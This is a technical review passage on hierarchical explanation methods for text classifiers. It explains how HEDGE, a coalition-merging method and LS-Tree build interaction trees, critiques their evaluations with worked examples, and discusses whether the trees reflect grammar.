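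This result is odd for a method meant to keep interacting words together. Both cuts separate "not" from "good", whose interaction is 3, and both lose the 0.5 that appears only when all three words are present. The chosen cut, before "good", also separates "very" from "good". It scores lower only because that interaction is −1, which cancels part of the 3. If HEDGE added up the absolute values of the broken interactions instead, the totals would be 3.5 for the cut after "not" and 4.5 for the cut before "good", and it would keep "very good" together.

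The sign of the index also matters because the published rule selects the lowest index, even when another is closer to zero. Suppose "not very good" appears in a review that the classifier judges positive overall. For the positive class, the scores become −3.5 for a cut after "not" and −2.5 for a cut after "very". If the neighbouring text has no effect, HEDGE now cuts after "not" and keeps "very good" together. As with ACD, the tree for a phrase can depend on the class being explained.

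The rule also tends to split up words that duplicate each other. If either of two words is enough to produce the prediction, as in a logical OR, each adds little when the other is present. Their interaction is then strongly negative, and HEDGE separates them early, as if they were unrelated. The next section describes a test on OR functions that HEDGE failed. Its scores can still help detect such duplication, though. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of typed decision models, measured how well several methods detected redundant evidence, using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. HEDGE scored 0.889, close to the Shapley interaction index's own 0.901.

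### The scores on the nodes

The index determines the shape of the tree, but it doesn't appear on the nodes. For the phrase scores, HEDGE runs the classifier on each span alone and computes the class margin:

ψ(span) = f_ŷ(span) − max f_y′(span).

Here f_ŷ is the output for the class the classifier predicted for the whole text, and the maximum is over the other classes. A positive score means the classifier would put the span in the same class as the full text. HEDGE colours each span in the displayed tree by this score.

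With two classes and logits, the margin for "not very good" is 1.5 at the root, 1 for "not very", −2 for "good", 1 for "not" and 0 for "very". The tree shows that "good" opposes the negative prediction but the full phrase supports it. The margins for "not very" and "good" add up to −1, so the interaction between them is 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5. But the tree never displays "very good", the most positive phrase in the example, and it shows "very" only as a neutral word attached to "not", so a reader can't see that "very" intensifies "good".

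Subtracting scores in the tree also shows a span's effect in context. For tabular data, Oh compares a feature's standalone effect with its effect in context and calls the feature "reversed" if the two have opposite signs. The standalone effect of "good" is −2, shown by the colour of its leaf. Its effect in context is the root's score minus the score of "not very", or 0.5, so "good" is reversed. The same subtraction works for any span and its sibling, but lower in the tree it leaves out the rest of the text.

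Readers need the colours to interpret the interactions correctly. Oh gives the example of an OR function with both inputs active and an AND function with only one active, which have the same Shapley interaction value. The features can substitute for each other in the OR case, while a missing condition switches one of them off in the AND case. In tests on known functions, interaction values alone never distinguished the two cases.

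HEDGE's node scores are essentially the phrase-alone scores that Jin and colleagues tested against human labels. Those scores did almost as well as SOC's on an LSTM but much worse on BERT. HEDGE's tree might still group the right words on BERT, but the colours that show its node scores may be unreliable.

### Top-down or bottom-up

Chen, Zheng and Ji also tried building trees from the bottom up with the same index, joining the two neighbouring spans that interacted most, but found that this worked worse. They attribute this to the bottom of the tree having many more spans than the top, so that leaving out the distant ones causes larger errors in the index. A bottom-up method starts with these errors, which accumulate as it joins spans.

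The HEDGE paper uses the example "a waste of good performance", which an LSTM classified as negative. The bottom-up tree joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while the top-down tree had "waste of good" as a separate phrase in the middle of the tree. In that phrase, "waste" reverses the sentiment of "good", and HEDGE gave it the highest score of any span.

The argument about errors is reasonable, since the first cut needs no approximation. But a top-down method's early cuts depend on the interaction between two long stretches of text, which combines many smaller interactions that can cancel, as they did in "not very good". A bad early cut is also permanent, because words on opposite sides of it can't be grouped together further down. One example isn't enough to show which approach has the worse problem. The comparison is also specific to this index, so it doesn't show that every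 top-down method beats every bottom-up one.

### AOPC and log-odds

To test whether the scores match the classifier's behaviour, Chen, Zheng and Ji used two measures that remove the highest-scoring words. The first is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ [ p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top k% of words) ].

The sum runs over N texts, and p(ŷ | x) is the probability of the class the classifier originally predicted. A higher AOPC means that the removed words mattered more. The name comes from an older version in Nguyen (2018), *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, which removed up to ten words one after another and averaged the falls in probability, approximating an area. The HEDGE version uses only one point on the curve of these falls, at k = 20, which means removing four words from a 20-word sentence.

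The second measure, called log-odds, replaces the top r% of words with padding tokens and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

Log-odds(r) = (1/N) Σ log [ p(ŷ | x with its top r% padded) / p(ŷ | x) ].

A lower log-odds score is better. Because the score uses ratios, it gives extra weight to texts where the probability falls almost to zero. A fall from 0.95 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.05 both count as 0.45 in AOPC, but they contribute −0.64 and −2.30 to log-odds.

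The table gives some of the SST-2 results, with k and r both set to 20. SampleShapley estimates Shapley values from random orders of the words, and KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted linear model.

| Method | AOPC, LSTM | AOPC, CNN | AOPC, BERT | Log-odds, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | −0.862 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | −0.836 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | −0.723 |
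| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | −0.765 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | −0.186 |
| CD | 0.384 | – | – | – |

HEDGE came first on all three networks, and again on a sample of 2,000 film reviews from IMDB, which are much longer. Most of its leads on SST are small, however. On BERT, removing HEDGE's top words lowered the predicted class's probability by 48 percentage points on average, against 46 for leave-one-out, which is a far simpler method. Leave-one-out even did better than HEDGE when the researchers removed fewer words. They suspect that this is because it selects words by the same criterion that the test uses. (There are broader objections to AOPC, which come up again with trees whose groups need not be adjacent words.)

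These numbers don't measure the quality of the tree, because the comparison between HEDGE and word-level methods used only the scores of the tree's leaves. Those scores come from running the classifier on one word at a time, so any tree over the same words would have the same AOPC. The test supports the scoring formula for single words, but not the Shapley interaction index, the cuts or the phrase scores.

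Chen, Zheng and Ji concluded from LIME's low score on BERT, 0.134, that it can't fully interpret such a deep network. But Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, repeated the comparison on their own BERT model for SST-2 and got 0.558 for LIME, 0.441 for HEDGE and 0.420 for leave-one-out. HEDGE's score is close to the original, while LIME's is four times as high. Using too few random samples probably wouldn't be enough to explain LIME's original score, since Nguyen found that increasing them from 500 to 5,000 raised its AOPC on a film-review network only from 0.21 to 0.24. Whatever the cause, LIME's failure on BERT seems specific to one experiment and shouldn't count as evidence for HEDGE.

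AOPC values from different papers are hard to compare. In the PE experiments, Chen and colleagues got an AOPC of only 0.134 for HEDGE with BERT on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the source of SST's sentences. HEDGE's rank among methods also varies. On the two models that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested this way, deleting words in the order given by HEDGE or by exact Shapley values changed the output fastest, and using occlusion's order changed it slowest.

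### The cohesion score

Chen, Zheng and Ji designed a third measure, the cohesion score, to test a whole phrase. They take the span with the highest importance score, remove its words from the text, and put them back one by one at random positions. The cohesion score is the average fall in the predicted class's probability over 100 such shuffles of each text. If the classifier uses the span as a phrase, scattering its words should lower the probability.

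| Method and network | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| HEDGE, CNN | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |

On the LSTM, HEDGE beat ACD on both datasets, but by only half a percentage point of probability on SST. Scattering the words of the top phrase barely changed the LSTM's predictions, whichever method chose the phrase. The effect was about six times as large on BERT, which the researchers took as a sign that BERT relies more on context.

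The measure does not control for span length. Scattering five words disturbs a sentence more than scattering two, and a single word cannot be scattered, so a method that gives its highest scores to longer spans has an advantage. Moving words also damages the grammar of the rest of the sentence. A fairer comparison would also scatter a random span of the same length from the same text and subtract its effect from that of the chosen span.

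### "Not a bad"

HEDGE's trees show how two networks handled negation differently. BERT correctly classified an SST sentence containing "not a bad" as positive, while the LSTM classified it as negative. In BERT's tree, HEDGE isolated "not a bad" at the first step and scored it as positive. In the LSTM's tree, "not" and "bad" showed no such interaction, and the negative score for "bad" carried through to the prediction. The same pattern appeared with "never fails", which only BERT interpreted correctly.

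These trees are useful because they show a specific fault. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network without a detectable interaction needs fixing. The LSTM's wrong predictions are consistent with this. "Not a bad" was also easier for HEDGE than "not very good", because it had no intensifier to push "bad" in the opposite direction.

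In another example, the LSTM misclassified as positive a review that called a film a bravura exercise in emptiness. HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, and its tree showed "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive. ACD gave the two words the opposite signs. Chen, Zheng and Ji count this as an error by ACD, but they judge by what the words mean to people, which may not be how this network used them, since it misclassified the review.

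### Guessing the prediction

The human test used nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 100 random IMDB reviews. For each explanation, workers saw the review and the highest-scoring word or phrase of up to five words. They guessed whether the model had predicted positive or negative, or answered "N/A" if they couldn't tell. The coherence score is the proportion of guesses that matched the model's prediction.

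| Method, explaining the LSTM | Coherence score |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| SampleShapley | 0.78 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

With 100 reviews, HEDGE's four-point lead over LIME could easily be chance, but its 21-point lead over ACD is too large to be chance. HEDGE also had an advantage over LIME and the other word-level methods because it could show up to five words where they showed one.

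A correct guess means that the phrase suggested the right class to a person, not that it caused the prediction. HEDGE gives its highest score to a span that the classifier puts firmly in the predicted class when given only that span. If people and the classifier usually agree about short phrases, people who see that span will guess correctly, even if the classifier based its prediction on another part of the review. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this mainly tests plausibility.

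Nguyen, whose test the researchers adapted, describes an example of the reverse problem. A classifier had learned from its training data to associate the names "Quentin" and "Clint" with positive reviews. When it mistakenly predicted that a review was positive, leave-one-out correctly included both names among the words behind the prediction. Most workers guessed wrong, so the explanation lost points even though the strange association it showed was real.

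Workers can also guess the model's prediction correctly by judging the review themselves. Nguyen checked for this by highlighting ten random words. When the model had correctly called a film review positive, workers still guessed its prediction 65% of the time. When it had wrongly called a positive review negative, they were right only 36% of the time, compared with 78% when the highlighted words were chosen by leave-one-out. The model's mistakes are therefore the most informative cases, but a random sample of reviews contains few of them. The LSTM in the HEDGE test was 87% accurate, so someone who ignored the phrases and judged every review correctly would have scored about 0.87, almost as much as HEDGE.

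*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) sets out four stricter rules for this kind of test. People should predict the model's output on new texts, since an explanation of a text can reveal the model's output for it. Their results should be compared with those of people who see no explanations. Half of the model's predictions should be wrong, and people should have to answer every time. The HEDGE test met none of the first three rules. It also broke the fourth by allowing "N/A", but it counted that answer as a miss, so workers gained nothing by skipping hard cases.

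When Hase and Bansal applied all four rules to film reviews, the benefit of explanations almost disappeared. Participants guessed 63% of the predictions correctly without explanations. Five explanation methods, including LIME, changed that figure by −2 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. None of the five was hierarchical, so HEDGE might do better, but nobody has shown this with HEDGE's own test. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them, which further weakens the evidence from the trust rankings for ACD and SOC.

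Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to guess classifiers' predictions on sets of texts where half the predictions were wrong. On several datasets, the models guessed more than 70% correctly from only a description of the task and the class names. Explanations added little. When the researchers hid the class names, the best "explanation" just revealed which class each label stood for.

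Chen, Zheng and Ji also ran their test on HEDGE's explanations of the other two networks. The coherence score was 0.84 for the CNN and 0.75 for BERT, even though BERT was the most accurate of the three, at 97%. They suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Workers who just read the reviews should have matched BERT nearly every time, so the low score is evidence that they were judging the phrases. But the score may be low because of HEDGE's explanations rather than BERT itself. HEDGE chooses its top phrase by running the classifier on isolated spans, which may work less well on BERT. Repeating the test on BERT with phrases chosen by SOC would help to show which is the cause.

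## Merging words into coalitions, and whether the trees follow grammar

HEDGE cuts a text where the Shapley interaction index is lowest, so a strong negative interaction leads it to separate two spans. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead joins two spans when their interaction is strong, whether positive or negative. The method builds its trees from the bottom up and works with any network because it needs only the classifier's outputs. The finished trees overlapped little with grammatical ones, so either the networks make little use of grammar or the method misses the grammar they use.

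### The benefit of a coalition

Zhang and colleagues treat a group of words as a coalition, a single player that is either wholly present or wholly masked. The coalition's benefit is its Shapley value minus the Shapley values its members would have separately:

B(S) = φ([S]) − Σ φ(a),

where the sum runs over the words a in S, and the square brackets mark a group that acts as one player. The words outside S are players throughout. To find φ(a) for one member, the calculation masks the other members, so the word never gets credit for working with them. A positive benefit means that the words do more together than apart. The paper's example is "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a novice, a sense that neither word has alone.

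In "not very good", the only player outside "very good" is "not", so each Shapley value is an average of two effects.

| Player | Effect when "not" is masked | Effect when "not" is present | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 3 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The benefit of "very good" is 1.25 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.75. The same calculation for "not very" gives −0.25. For two words, the benefit is the Shapley interaction index. The signs here are for the positive class, so they are the reverse of those in HEDGE's table. The definition also covers larger groups. With all three words in the coalition, no other players remain, and the benefit is the output for the phrase minus the outputs for the separate words: −1.5 − (−1 + 0 + 2) = −2.5.

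This total is split among the joins of a tree. Each join's share is the benefit of the new group minus the benefits of the two groups it combines, and a single word's benefit is zero. If "very" joins "good" first, that join's share is 0.75 and the root's is −2.5 − 0.75 = −3.25. Adding both shares to the words' separate outputs, which sum to 1, gives the prediction of −1.5. A reader can therefore account for the whole output from the leaves and joins, which HEDGE's index doesn't allow.

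The −3.25 at the root is the sum of two parts. The first, −3.5, is the interaction between "not" and "very good" as whole units. The second, +0.25, corrects the value for joining "very" and "good". Those two words interact by 1 when "not" is masked, but their join is scored at 0.75, the average with and without "not". Zhang and colleagues report the share of each join that comes from interactions between the two groups, which here is 3.5/(3.5 + 0.25), or 93%.

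### Choosing the next pair

To decide which neighbours to join, the method compares their interaction with everything else they do. It calls the result the density of modelled interactions:

r(a, b) = |B_ab| / ( |B_ab| + |B_left| + |B_right| + |φ_a| + |φ_b| ).

B_ab is the interaction between neighbours a and b, B_left is the interaction between a and the group to its left, and B_right is the interaction between b and the group to its right. The last two terms are the neighbours' own Shapley values. At each step, the method joins the adjacent pair with the highest density, so it follows the contiguity rule.

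| Pair | Their interaction | Interaction with other neighbours | Shapley values | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very, good | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 + 0.83 | 0.35 |
| not, very | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.67 + 0.33 | 0.06 |

The entries are absolute values. "Very good" merges first, and "not" joins it at the root. The tree would be the same for the negative class, because reversing every sign doesn't change the formula's result. ACD and HEDGE can both build a different tree for this phrase when the class changes.

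Because density is a ratio, words that hardly affect the prediction can still have a high density. Two words with Shapley values of 0.01 and an interaction of 0.01 have a density of 0.33 if they don't interact with their other neighbours, which is almost as high as the density of "very good". The order in which words merge therefore doesn't show which phrases matter most, and among unimportant words, small errors in the estimates could determine that order.

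Opposing interactions can also cancel within a benefit, so the −2.5 for "not very good" doesn't show that "very" strengthens "good". *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by finding two divisions of a group into consecutive coalitions, one with the highest total value and one with the lowest. Suppose that "not very good" stands in a longer text whose other words have no effect. Valued separately, its three words total 1. The highest total is 2, from "not" plus "very good", a gain of 1. The lowest is −1.5, from keeping the whole phrase together, a loss of 2.5. The difference between the highest and lowest totals, 3.5, measures how much the words interact in either direction.

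### Why the sign matters

Words that duplicate each other, such as "dull" and "tedious" in a negative review, interact negatively, like the inputs of a logical OR. Two words that have an effect only together behave like the inputs of a logical AND.

| Words present | Output of AND | Output of OR |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Interaction** | **+1** | **−1** |

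A method that merges words with large positive interactions will join the AND pair early and the OR pair as late as possible. But the classifier treats the OR pair as a unit too, because all that matters is whether at least one of the words is present.

The function (a or b) and (c or d), with all four variables present, shows what goes wrong. The Shapley interaction index is −0.67 within each pair (a and b, c and d), but +0.33 for b and c, because the function needs at least one variable from each pair. A bottom-up rule that picks the largest signed value therefore joins b to c, across the boundary between the pairs. HEDGE makes a similar mistake from the top. Cutting between b and c scores 1, since neither pair is enough alone, while cutting after a scores 0, so HEDGE cuts after a and splits the first pair. The density is 0.44 for a and b and 0.15 for b and c, so the coalition method starts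 with a correct pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,048 Boolean functions of 11 variables. Half of the functions used AND within each group of variables and OR between groups, and the other half did the reverse. A row of 11 variables can be cut into consecutive groups in exactly 1,024 ways, so each half presumably contains every grouping once. Recall is the percentage of true groups that appear in the tree. F1 also takes into account the percentage of the tree's groups that are true.

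| Method | F1, AND within groups | F1, OR within groups | Recall, AND within groups | Recall, OR within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition method | 45.02 | 45.62 | 96.60 | 98.94 |
| SHAP interactions, signed | 46.02 | 0.00 | 99.80 | 0.00 |
| SHAP interactions, absolute | 29.77 | 29.74 | 61.27 | 61.22 |
| HEDGE | 46.02 | 0.00 | 99.80 | 0.00 |

SHAP interactions are a pairwise version of the Shapley index. The researchers built trees from them by repeatedly joining the pair of neighbours with the largest value. Random trees had an average F1 of 13.18 and a recall of 27.78.

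All the F1 scores are low because most joins in a tree can't match a true group. A binary tree over 11 variables makes ten joins, but a function has on average fewer than three groups of two or more variables, if every grouping occurs once. Recall is therefore easier to interpret than F1. HEDGE found nearly every AND group but no OR groups. Random trees did better than HEDGE on the OR half, so HEDGE's rule steers it away from OR groups.

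Ignoring the sign by using absolute SHAP values made the results for the two halves equal, but the trees contained only 61% of the groups. The coalition method found almost all of them, perhaps because its density score is lower for a pair whose members also interact strongly with other neighbours. The test proves that HEDGE's rule can miss groups of interchangeable words. But the test functions have sharp boundaries and no irrelevant variables, so the results don't establish how often classifiers treat words as interchangeable.

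Later work gives OR its own kind of interaction instead of a negative number. An AND pair changes the output only if both words are present, and an OR pair changes it only if both are missing. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves more generally that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) splits a network's output into AND and OR terms, looking for the split that needs the fewest terms to reproduce the output for every masked version of the input. OR terms can make the explanation much shorter. For example, an OR of three words takes seven AND terms but only one OR term. But *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) points out that there is still no standard way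 to make the split, so the same output can have several explanations.

### Sampling cost and scattered phrases

Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every combination of words, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them by sampling random orders of the words. They estimated each sentence's word values twice and measured the disagreement, finding that the values became stable at about 1,000 samples. They also compared the estimated benefits with exact ones on sentences of up to ten words, and 1,000 samples were again enough. The estimates for BERT were much less stable than those for the other networks and had larger errors. The researchers attribute this to more complex interactions inside BERT, which therefore require more samples.

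One random order of a 20-word sentence takes about 20 runs of the classifier, so 1,000 orders take about 20,000 runs and give only the values of single words. HEDGE's whole search takes about 3,000 runs. For very short texts, exact calculation takes fewer runs than sampling orders. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 combinations of words, and once the classifier has scored them all, every benefit in the tree can be calculated from those scores.

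The researchers also used HEDGE's cohesion score, which measures how much the predicted class's probability drops when the words of the top phrase are scattered through the sentence. They ran their own implementation of HEDGE on five networks trained on SST-2, including ELMo, which computes word vectors with LSTMs that process text in both directions.

| Network | Coalition method | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|
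| BERT | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| ELMo | 0.133 | 0.131 |
| CNN | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| LSTM | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Transformer | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The coalition method scored higher every time, but the margin was clear only on the CNN and the LSTM. HEDGE's original paper reported 0.124 for BERT on SST, nearly four times the 0.033 measured here. This gap between two implementations of the same method is much larger than the gap between the two methods on BERT.

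In most of the sentiment trees, distinctly positive or negative phrases formed within the first few joins. One review contains the phrase "a wildly inconsistent emotional". The word "emotional" counted as positive by itself, but its interaction with "inconsistent" made the pair negative, and the network correctly classified the whole review as negative. Such a join is useful because it shows where a word's effect changed direction.

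### Overlap with parse trees

Each network also produced trees for a second task, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), where a classifier labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The trees looked quite different there. BERT tended to combine noun phrases first and attach the subject almost last, much as a linguist would. ELMo and the LSTM often made small groups around a preposition or an article, such as "vacation in" and "the earth", and the plain transformer tended to add neighbouring groups one after another.

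Zhang and colleagues measured how much their trees overlap with grammar by comparing them with trees from a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. They computed the F1 score between the groups in the two sets of trees.

| Source of the tree | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.06 | 17.67 |
| ELMo | 15.38 | 16.72 |
| CNN | 15.19 | 11.69 |
| LSTM | 12.65 | 29.06 |
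| Transformer | 3.45 | 23.49 |
| Random joins | 15.12 | 16.32 |
| Left-branching | 2.68 | 12.27 |
| Right-branching | 60.46 | 47.35 |

A right-branching tree attaches each word to everything after it, as in "the [film [is [not good]]]", without using the network or the meaning of the words. English phrases often have this shape, so right-branching trees match the parser's trees much better than any network's trees do. On SST-2, BERT's trees matched the parser's barely better than random trees did.

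The researchers conclude that the interactions in these networks differ greatly from human knowledge of grammar. This is believable for sentiment, because a classifier can judge a film review from a few evaluative words and their modifiers without working out which noun is the subject. BERT's higher score on CoLA than on SST-2 fits this idea, since judging grammaticality requires grammar. But the LSTM and the transformer score much lower on CoLA than on SST-2. They may have learned CoLA badly, in which case their trees would reflect little grammar.

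The method could also cause some of the mismatch. It joins words greedily, so one wrong early join rules out several correct groups later. The density can also lead it to join unimportant words because of tiny interactions. A parser's tree may split a phrase into three or more branches, while these trees always split in two, so a perfect match is often impossible.

### Taking the grammar as given

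Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, had earlier avoided the problem of grouping by letting a parser supply the tree. Their reason was that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as an explanation. They run the classifier on the phrase at each node, with the other words replaced by blanks, and look for word scores whose sums come as close as possible to these outputs:

minimise Σ [ v(S) − Σ ψᵢ ]².

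The outer sum runs over the phrases S in the tree, and the inner sum adds the scores ψᵢ of the words in S. The original method takes v from the logarithm of a class's probability, but the made-up outputs for "not very good" can also illustrate the method. The tree has five nodes: the three words, "very good" and the full phrase.

| Word | Fit to the five nodes (LS-Tree) | Fit to all combinations | Shapley value |
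|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2.19 | −2.31 | −2.67 |
| very | −0.06 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| good | 1.94 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

LS-Tree gives "good" a score close to 2, the model's output for that word alone. The parse tree has no node for "not … good", so the calculation leaves out one of the combinations in which "good" has a low contribution.

Chen and Jordan justify the formula with the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that averages a word's effect over all sets of other words with equal weight. They argue that LS-Tree extends it to games where only some coalitions are allowed. However, the best linear fit gives Banzhaf values only if it includes a constant, which LS-Tree's formula leaves out. Without a constant, the fit to all combinations gives "good" a score of 1.19, while its Banzhaf value is 0.88. This weakens the theoretical argument, but the scores can still be useful as a fit.

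LS-Tree finds interactions by measuring how far the classifier's outputs differ from a sum of word scores. For each node, it fits the word scores with and without that node, leaving out any larger phrase that contains it. Without the node for "very good", the scores for "very" and "good" are 0 and 2. With it, they rise to 0.33 and 2.33, and the interaction score is the total change, +0.67. At the root, the total change is −1.98. The signs and order match those of the simple interaction scores, +1 and −3.5, but the numbers are smaller because a fit moves only part of the way towards each new output. If a classifier only adds up word weights, every interaction score is zero.

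The method runs the classifier once per node, or at most 39 times for a 20-word sentence with a binary tree. This takes far less computation than estimating coalition benefits because the parser has already supplied the groups to examine.

### What LS-Tree found in sentiment classifiers

Chen and Jordan applied LS-Tree to a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, each trained on SST, IMDB and Yelp reviews. They compared LS-Tree's word scores with the weights of a linear classifier to see how far each network departs from adding up word weights. On SST, the average correlation was 0.59 for the CNN, 0.58 for the LSTM and 0.47 for BERT. BERT had the lowest correlation on all three datasets.

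A high correlation doesn't rule out important interactions. For the review "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's word scores correlated at 0.94 with the linear weights, yet the highest signed interaction was at the node that joins "funny" to "but perilously slight". Chen and Jordan therefore also measured how high in the parse tree the strongest interactions lie. BERT's were generally the highest, so its strongest interactions involve longer phrases.

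For words that signal negation or contrast, the table gives the average interaction score at the node just above each word in SST, divided by the network's average over all nodes. A value of 1 means an average interaction. The last column gives the same ratio for the word by itself.

| Word | CNN | LSTM | BERT | BERT, word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 4.38 |
| but | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.15 | 1.76 |
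| yet | 0.57 | 1.45 | 1.67 | 3.12 |
| though | 0.21 | 1.15 | 1.53 | 3.27 |
| although | 0.92 | 0.34 | 1.74 | 3.26 |

All three networks responded to "not" and "but" in combination with neighbouring words, but on SST only BERT did so consistently for the rarer conjunctions. On Yelp, which has far more training data, the CNN and the LSTM largely matched BERT. BERT's advantage on the smaller dataset may come from its pretraining on a large amount of text.

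The high scores for "not" alone mean that the networks also treat the word itself as evidence. Chen and Jordan suggest that it is unevenly distributed between positive and negative reviews. LS-Tree scores a single word by the classifier's output on that word, but scores a node above it by a change in fitted values. The two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, so the table can't show that BERT relies more on the presence of "not" than on what it negates.

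A smaller test used "while", which can mark a contrast or a period of time. BERT gave the clearest results, with a ratio at the node above "while" of 2.17 in a Yelp review with "while the place has a great reputation" and 0.06 in a review about walking "while the snow blew in our faces". Chen and Jordan report that the ratio was above average only for the contrasting sense in all three networks, but their figures don't support this for the LSTM, which had a ratio of 1.76 in the review about snow. The test used three reviews, so it only illustrates what the scores can show.

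LS-Tree may also help detect overfitting, where a network learns accidental details of its training data. Before a network began to overfit, interaction scores varied about equally on training and test sentences. Afterwards, they varied more on the test sentences. Chen and Jordan based a significance test on this difference, using 300 sentences from each set. The test needs no labels for the test sentences, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training without holding back labelled data.

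None of these experiments can show whether a network groups words grammatically, because every LS-Tree explanation uses the parser's tree. If BERT combined "vacation" and "in" before anything else, the tree would have no node for that pair. *SyntaxShap* (2024), which explains generated text with Shapley-style word scores, has the same limitation because it considers only coalitions that fit the sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it modifies. This restriction also means that its scores no longer have to sum to the output. *Using Integrated Gradients and Constituency Parse Trees to explain Linguistic Acceptability* (Nayak and Timmapathini, 2021) adds up integrated gradients over the phrases of a parse tree, so its phrase scores contain no interactions.

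A tree can also take grammar into account without copying it. In PE, Chen and colleagues train a small model to recover dependency trees from BERT's word vectors, and use its output as one term in deciding which words to join. With this term, the tree for "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?" grouped "center" with "temperature", "the" and "earth" at one level. Without it, a second "the" took the place of "center". The improvement is sensible, but this is only one example. When Chen and colleagues tested removing the grammar term, they measured only the word scores, where the term mattered much less than the effect of deleting the word.

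### Networks with a known grammar

Testing whether interaction scores can recover grammar at all requires a network that certainly uses it. Jumelet and Zuidema trained such networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages. In one, Dyck-2, a string is correct if its round and square brackets are properly nested, and the incorrect strings differ from correct ones by a single bracket. A network can't solve this task perfectly without tracking which brackets belong together.

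A faithful method should therefore find a strong interaction between each bracket and its partner. For each bracket, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the other brackets, then rescaled the partner's rank so that a score of 1 means the partner always came first and about 0.5 is chance. They also tried different replacements for the masked brackets.

| Method | Vector of zeros | Bracket of the other type | Brackets sampled to fit the rest |
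|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Removing both brackets | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – |

The Shapley–Taylor index is a variant of the Shapley interaction index, and integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients twice. On a network that had mastered the grammar, the Shapley index scored barely above chance with zeros as the replacement, but perfectly with brackets of the other type. Changing one bracket of a pair makes the string invalid, and changing its partner as well makes it valid again, so the interaction between them is large. On a language of palindromes, the Shapley index scored only 0.472 with zeros, but 1 with replacements sampled from real strings.

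These results suggest that the low overlap Zhang and colleagues found could come from their method, which replaces masked words with a dummy vector, much like the zeros here. A network could follow grammar closely and still produce trees that don't follow it.

But the lesson doesn't carry over neatly to real sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema repeated the test with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on CoLA sentences of at most 14 words. They measured whether each word interacted most with its parent in the dependency tree. Zeros now gave the Shapley index its best score, 0.746, while randomly sampled words gave about 0.70. When both words were removed, a padding token worked best (0.757) and sampled words scored at chance. They call this the attribution generalisation problem. A method shown to be faithful on a small artificial task may not be the best one for a language model, and nobody knows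 how to transfer the guarantee.

Scores around 0.75 are well above chance, but they don't necessarily contradict the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. A word can interact strongly with its grammatical parent even if a greedy series of joins doesn't reproduce the parser's phrases. Jumelet and Zuidema also compared their scores only with chance. A word's parent is often right beside it, and neighbouring words tend to interact more for many reasons, so part of the agreement may come from distance. Agreement with the dependency tree also correlated only weakly (0.14) with RoBERTa's prediction that a sentence was acceptable.

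### Separating grammar from distance

Saphra and Lopez found that, among pairs of words the same distance apart in a sentence, grammatically closer words interact more in their LSTM. The pattern was clearest for words far apart, and it held for both content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and function words, such as articles.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, repeated this with the Shapley–Taylor index on BERT and on GPT-2, which predicts the next word of a text. Distance had the largest effect in both models. When they held it fixed, every statistically significant correlation between grammatical distance and interaction was negative, so words closer in the dependency tree interacted more. This effect was stronger in BERT, particularly for words far apart. BERT also had stronger interactions within idioms and other fixed expressions than between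 average pairs of words, as expected if it treats such expressions as units. GPT-2 showed this mainly when the words were further from each other and from the word it was predicting.

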